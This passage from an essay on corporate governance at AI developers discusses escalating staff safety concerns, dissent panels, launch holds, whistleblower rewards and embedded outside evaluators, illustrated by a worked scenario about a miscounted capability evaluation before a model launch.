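Directors should also see the concern in the reporter's own words. She writes one page, and management replies on a separate page. The concerns officer may remove only technical secrets and details that identify her. A director without technical training could be misled by a confident reporter who is wrong, or by a confident executive, so the committee needs an adviser who does not work for management.

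Internal audit offers another way for concerns to reach the board without going through management, if it reports directly to the board, as Schuett recommends. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, and seven got zero for involving internal audit. They scored only the commitments written in the frameworks, so some of these companies may have internal auditors that their frameworks leave out.

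Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these studies come from other industries. He accepts that auditors slow a company down and can find only the problems they have the skill to recognise. Auditors at an AI developer should reopen a sample of closed safety concerns and check whether the answers were right. If they checked only that someone had replied on time, they would repeat the mistake of Wells Fargo's auditors.

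### Making someone decide

Faster escalation does not help if the decision-maker hears the concern but never answers it. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between channels that inform leaders of a disagreement and those that have to resolve it. Her model for the second kind is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure for staff who disagree with a technical judgment. A three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the case, and the dissenter can appeal. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI's policy mentions neither an appeal nor a direct path to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

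At an AI developer, the process should end in a written decision signed by the person with authority over the release. It should state the concern, each side's estimate of the risk and the reason for going ahead or stopping. Over the years, the company could compare these estimates with what happened and learn whose judgment to trust. Executives may resist signing a document that accepts a 3% risk of serious harm, because it could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Others will sign something vague, so the panel should be able to send back a decision that does not answer the concern.

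The evidence for dissent procedures is thin. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using them, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it.

The panel's work is also wasted if the model is released before the panel finishes, so someone must be able to delay a release. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing and leave unclear who has the final say. In Toyota's factories, anyone on the production line who suspects a problem can pull a cord to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system for training runs, in which longer halts need more senior approval. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this, and describes a weaker version in which staff request a pause and reviewers must answer quickly.

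The weaker version is probably enough for a commercial release, where decision-makers usually have days rather than minutes. The chief safety officer could hold a launch for 72 hours on her own authority, and only the board's safety committee could extend the hold or lift it early. An officer who depends on the chief executive for her job and her shares may never use this power, so the committee should also appoint her and set her pay.

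### Going outside the company

Even a good internal process can end in the wrong decision. In Iwasaki's (2025) model, internal reports prevent corporate crime by removing the opportunity for it, while outside whistleblowing deters it by making sanctions more likely. Giving employees a way to report to a regulator may therefore make managers take internal reports more seriously, even if nobody uses it.

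Companies cannot count on any one kind of outsider to catch the misconduct they miss. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 17% of the frauds, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The sample leaves out frauds that companies stopped before the public heard of them, so it doesn't show how well internal channels work.

Financial rewards seem to lead more employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare than in other industries. In a study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the frauds in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries. They found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had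 any effect, although their data end only two years after it became law. In a later summary, they recommended rewards for exposing corporate fraud in general.

Newer work is more cautious about rewarding whistleblowers. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which managers stop telling employees about defects if rewards are very large, because they expect employees to report the defects instead of fixing them. Executives at an AI developer could react similarly by restricting who sees test results. Rewards may also draw reports away from internal channels. In a study by Iwasaki that the National Law Review describes, 61.1% of participants with a strong concern for others and 45.5% of more individualistic participants would report internally first even if they might lose a reward.

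Rewards are a poor fit for lawful risks because the SEC considers awards only in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions, and a dangerous but legal release leads to no sanctions. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, examined cases eligible for awards from 2011 to 2025. About 60% of the sanctions came from cases that involved poor record-keeping, and about 1% from insider trading. They suspect that the programme steers the SEC towards misconduct that leaves a paper trail inside a company, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

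An independent evaluator who already works inside the company can respond sooner than a regulator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give such evaluators employee-like access, and compares four arrangements for escalating their concerns.

| Who receives the concern | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified | Easy for a developer to accept | It may never reach a senior person |
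| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person has to answer for the response | That person may play it down or lack authority |
| The board or another oversight body | It can overrule management | It must be independent and able to compel action |
| A government body | It can step in when the company refuses | Developers may decline to host evaluators |

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take concerns to the named employee, and to the board if a concern is serious or remains unresolved. They would later add a government body for exceptional cases. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer.

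Early visits suggest that such evaluators find real problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused, so we can learn little from this visit about how a disagreement would end. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any nonpublic information from their report.

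Staff may tell an evaluator things they have not told their managers, but they may also censor themselves when one is present. Evaluators who stay for years can also grow too close to their hosts. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings. The OCC keeps examiners permanently at the largest US banks, and its experience with Wells Fargo shows that examiners with access can still fail to ask the right question.

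### A concern one week before a launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure in at least 20% of attempts. The evaluation lead has told executives that the model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts. A researcher notices that 50 of those attempts crashed before finishing and that the lead counted them as failures. Without the crashed attempts, the success rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%, which is above the 20% threshold.

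On Monday morning she tells the lead, who promises to look into it after the launch. At 18:00 she reports it to a hotline like those at the banks. On Wednesday a compliance officer acknowledges the report and opens a case of suspected falsification. The launch goes ahead. Two days later the officer interviews the lead, who shows that the written test procedure counts crashed attempts as failures. After 30 days the officer closes the case because nobody broke a rule, although nobody has found out what the model can do. The directors' next quarterly report lists one unsubstantiated allegation of research misconduct.

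Under the proposed system, the same report takes a different course.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:00 | Researcher | Reports the concern anonymously and enters the launch date. The log notifies the concerns officer, the chief safety officer and the board's safety committee |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Concerns officer | Asks her which attempts crashed, and finds two earlier complaints in the log about the same testing software |
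| Wednesday 09:00 | Review panel | Orders a rerun of the 50 crashed attempts |
| Friday 09:00 | Review panel | Learns that the model succeeded in 9 of the 50 |
| Friday 16:00 | Chief safety officer | Holds the launch for 72 hours |
| Monday 11:00 | Board's safety committee | Reads a page from the researcher and a page from the evaluation lead, then decides |
| Monday 15:00 | Concerns officer | Sends the researcher the decision and the reasons for it |

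The corrected result is (12 + 9) ÷ 100, or 21%. Both the lead and the researcher were wrong about the figure, but the researcher was right that the model had reached the threshold. The committee still has to use its judgment, because chance alone could easily move a result from 100 attempts by four percentage points. The head of product argues that 21% is hardly different from 19%. The committee delays the launch by ten days so engineers can add the safeguards, and records that it preferred to keep to a threshold set in advance.

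If the model had succeeded in only two of the 50 repeated attempts, the result would have been 14%. The launch would have gone ahead on time, and the false alarm would have used two days of computing and some hours of staff time.

The example favors the proposed system because a rerun could settle the main question in two days. If the researcher had thought the 20% threshold itself was too high, the panel would have had only competing opinions to weigh. A committee determined to launch could still have done so on Monday afternoon, but the researcher would then have had a signed explanation to take to the outside evaluator or the state attorney general.

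### False alarms, overload and leaks

Many reports turn out to need no action. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described an older study of nearly 200,000 reports at 500 organisations, in which 65% were serious enough to investigate and 46% led to some action. Tips to the authorities may be less reliable. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* reports that the US Justice Department's Criminal Division thought almost 40% of more than 300 tips in 2025 deserved further investigation. Predictions about AI risk will probably have a lower success rate than either, since they often concern unlikely events.

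A low success rate can still be worth it. Suppose a three-day pause costs $5 million and the harm it might prevent would cost $1 billion. Pausing breaks even if the chance that it prevents the harm is

5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005

or one in 200. Even if 199 out of 200 pauses were unnecessary, the policy would cost the company and the public no more than it saved. The weak point in this calculation is the word "prevents", because a pause helps only if someone uses the time to fix the problem. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore alarms.

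The workload should be manageable. If a developer receives 60 safety concerns a year and a panel spends 50 hours on each of the 12 that meet a threshold, the total is 600 hours, or about a third of one full-time job. If many more concerns arrive, the company can merge duplicates and appoint more reviewers. It should not tell staff to send fewer reports, which is what TD Bank did when its team fell behind. The board should see the size of any backlog.

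Each additional reader of a report could leak it. The log can list a concern that a test may have understated a biological capability without explaining how to reproduce the result. The panel can read the full evidence on company computers that record who opens each file. Charnock and colleagues propose similar controls for outside evaluators, including restrictions on taking copies away. But access records can reveal who wrote an anonymous report, so security staff should need the concerns officer's written approval to search them for that purpose.

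Staff also need a written list of the outside contacts they may talk to and the subjects they may discuss with each. Such a list would have made the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers easier to judge. It would also protect the company, because an employee who went beyond the list could not claim to have misunderstood. For questions the list does not cover, employees can use AIWI's service to consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

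### Testing whether the channel works

A company can have all these measures on paper and still not know whether they work. It can test them as Soltes did. He called hotlines, asked whether he could report anonymously and, if so, said he would call back later. He also sent companies four written inquiries, about accounting, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and checked for replies after two weeks. He worded the inquiries as questions about something that might happen, partly to avoid prompting an expensive investigation.

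More than 90% of companies replied in time, which is evidence that most hotlines are not just for show, but their answers were less consistent. In one inquiry, a city council member who might influence zoning decisions wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school. The 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more information split about evenly between yes and no. Soltes also found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, and that those with more regulatory violations in recent years were more likely to do so. A prompt reply is not enough to show that a channel works.

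An AI developer's internal auditors could run similar trials several times a year. A volunteer researcher would report an invented flaw in a test, and the auditors would record when the report reached the log, the panel and the board's committee, and whether its meaning had changed. They should choose a flaw with a known answer, so that they can check whether the panel reached that answer. A few successes would be weak evidence that the channel works, because a channel that loses one report in four would still pass five trials in a row about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). It would pass ten in a row only about 6% of the time.

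Trial reports take up reviewers' time, and staff who discover one may start to suspect that real concerns are tests too. The company can reduce these problems by telling staff that trials take place, running only a few, and revealing each one before it delays a launch. The auditors should also ask junior employees where they would take a safety concern and whether they would expect an answer.

Trials with invented flaws are least useful for testing the final stage, because nobody gives up revenue over a flaw that isn't real. To check that stage, directors can pick the safety concern from the past year that would have cost the most to act on and ask to see the signed decision. If every costly concern ended in a decision to go ahead, they should have someone from outside the company read the reasons.
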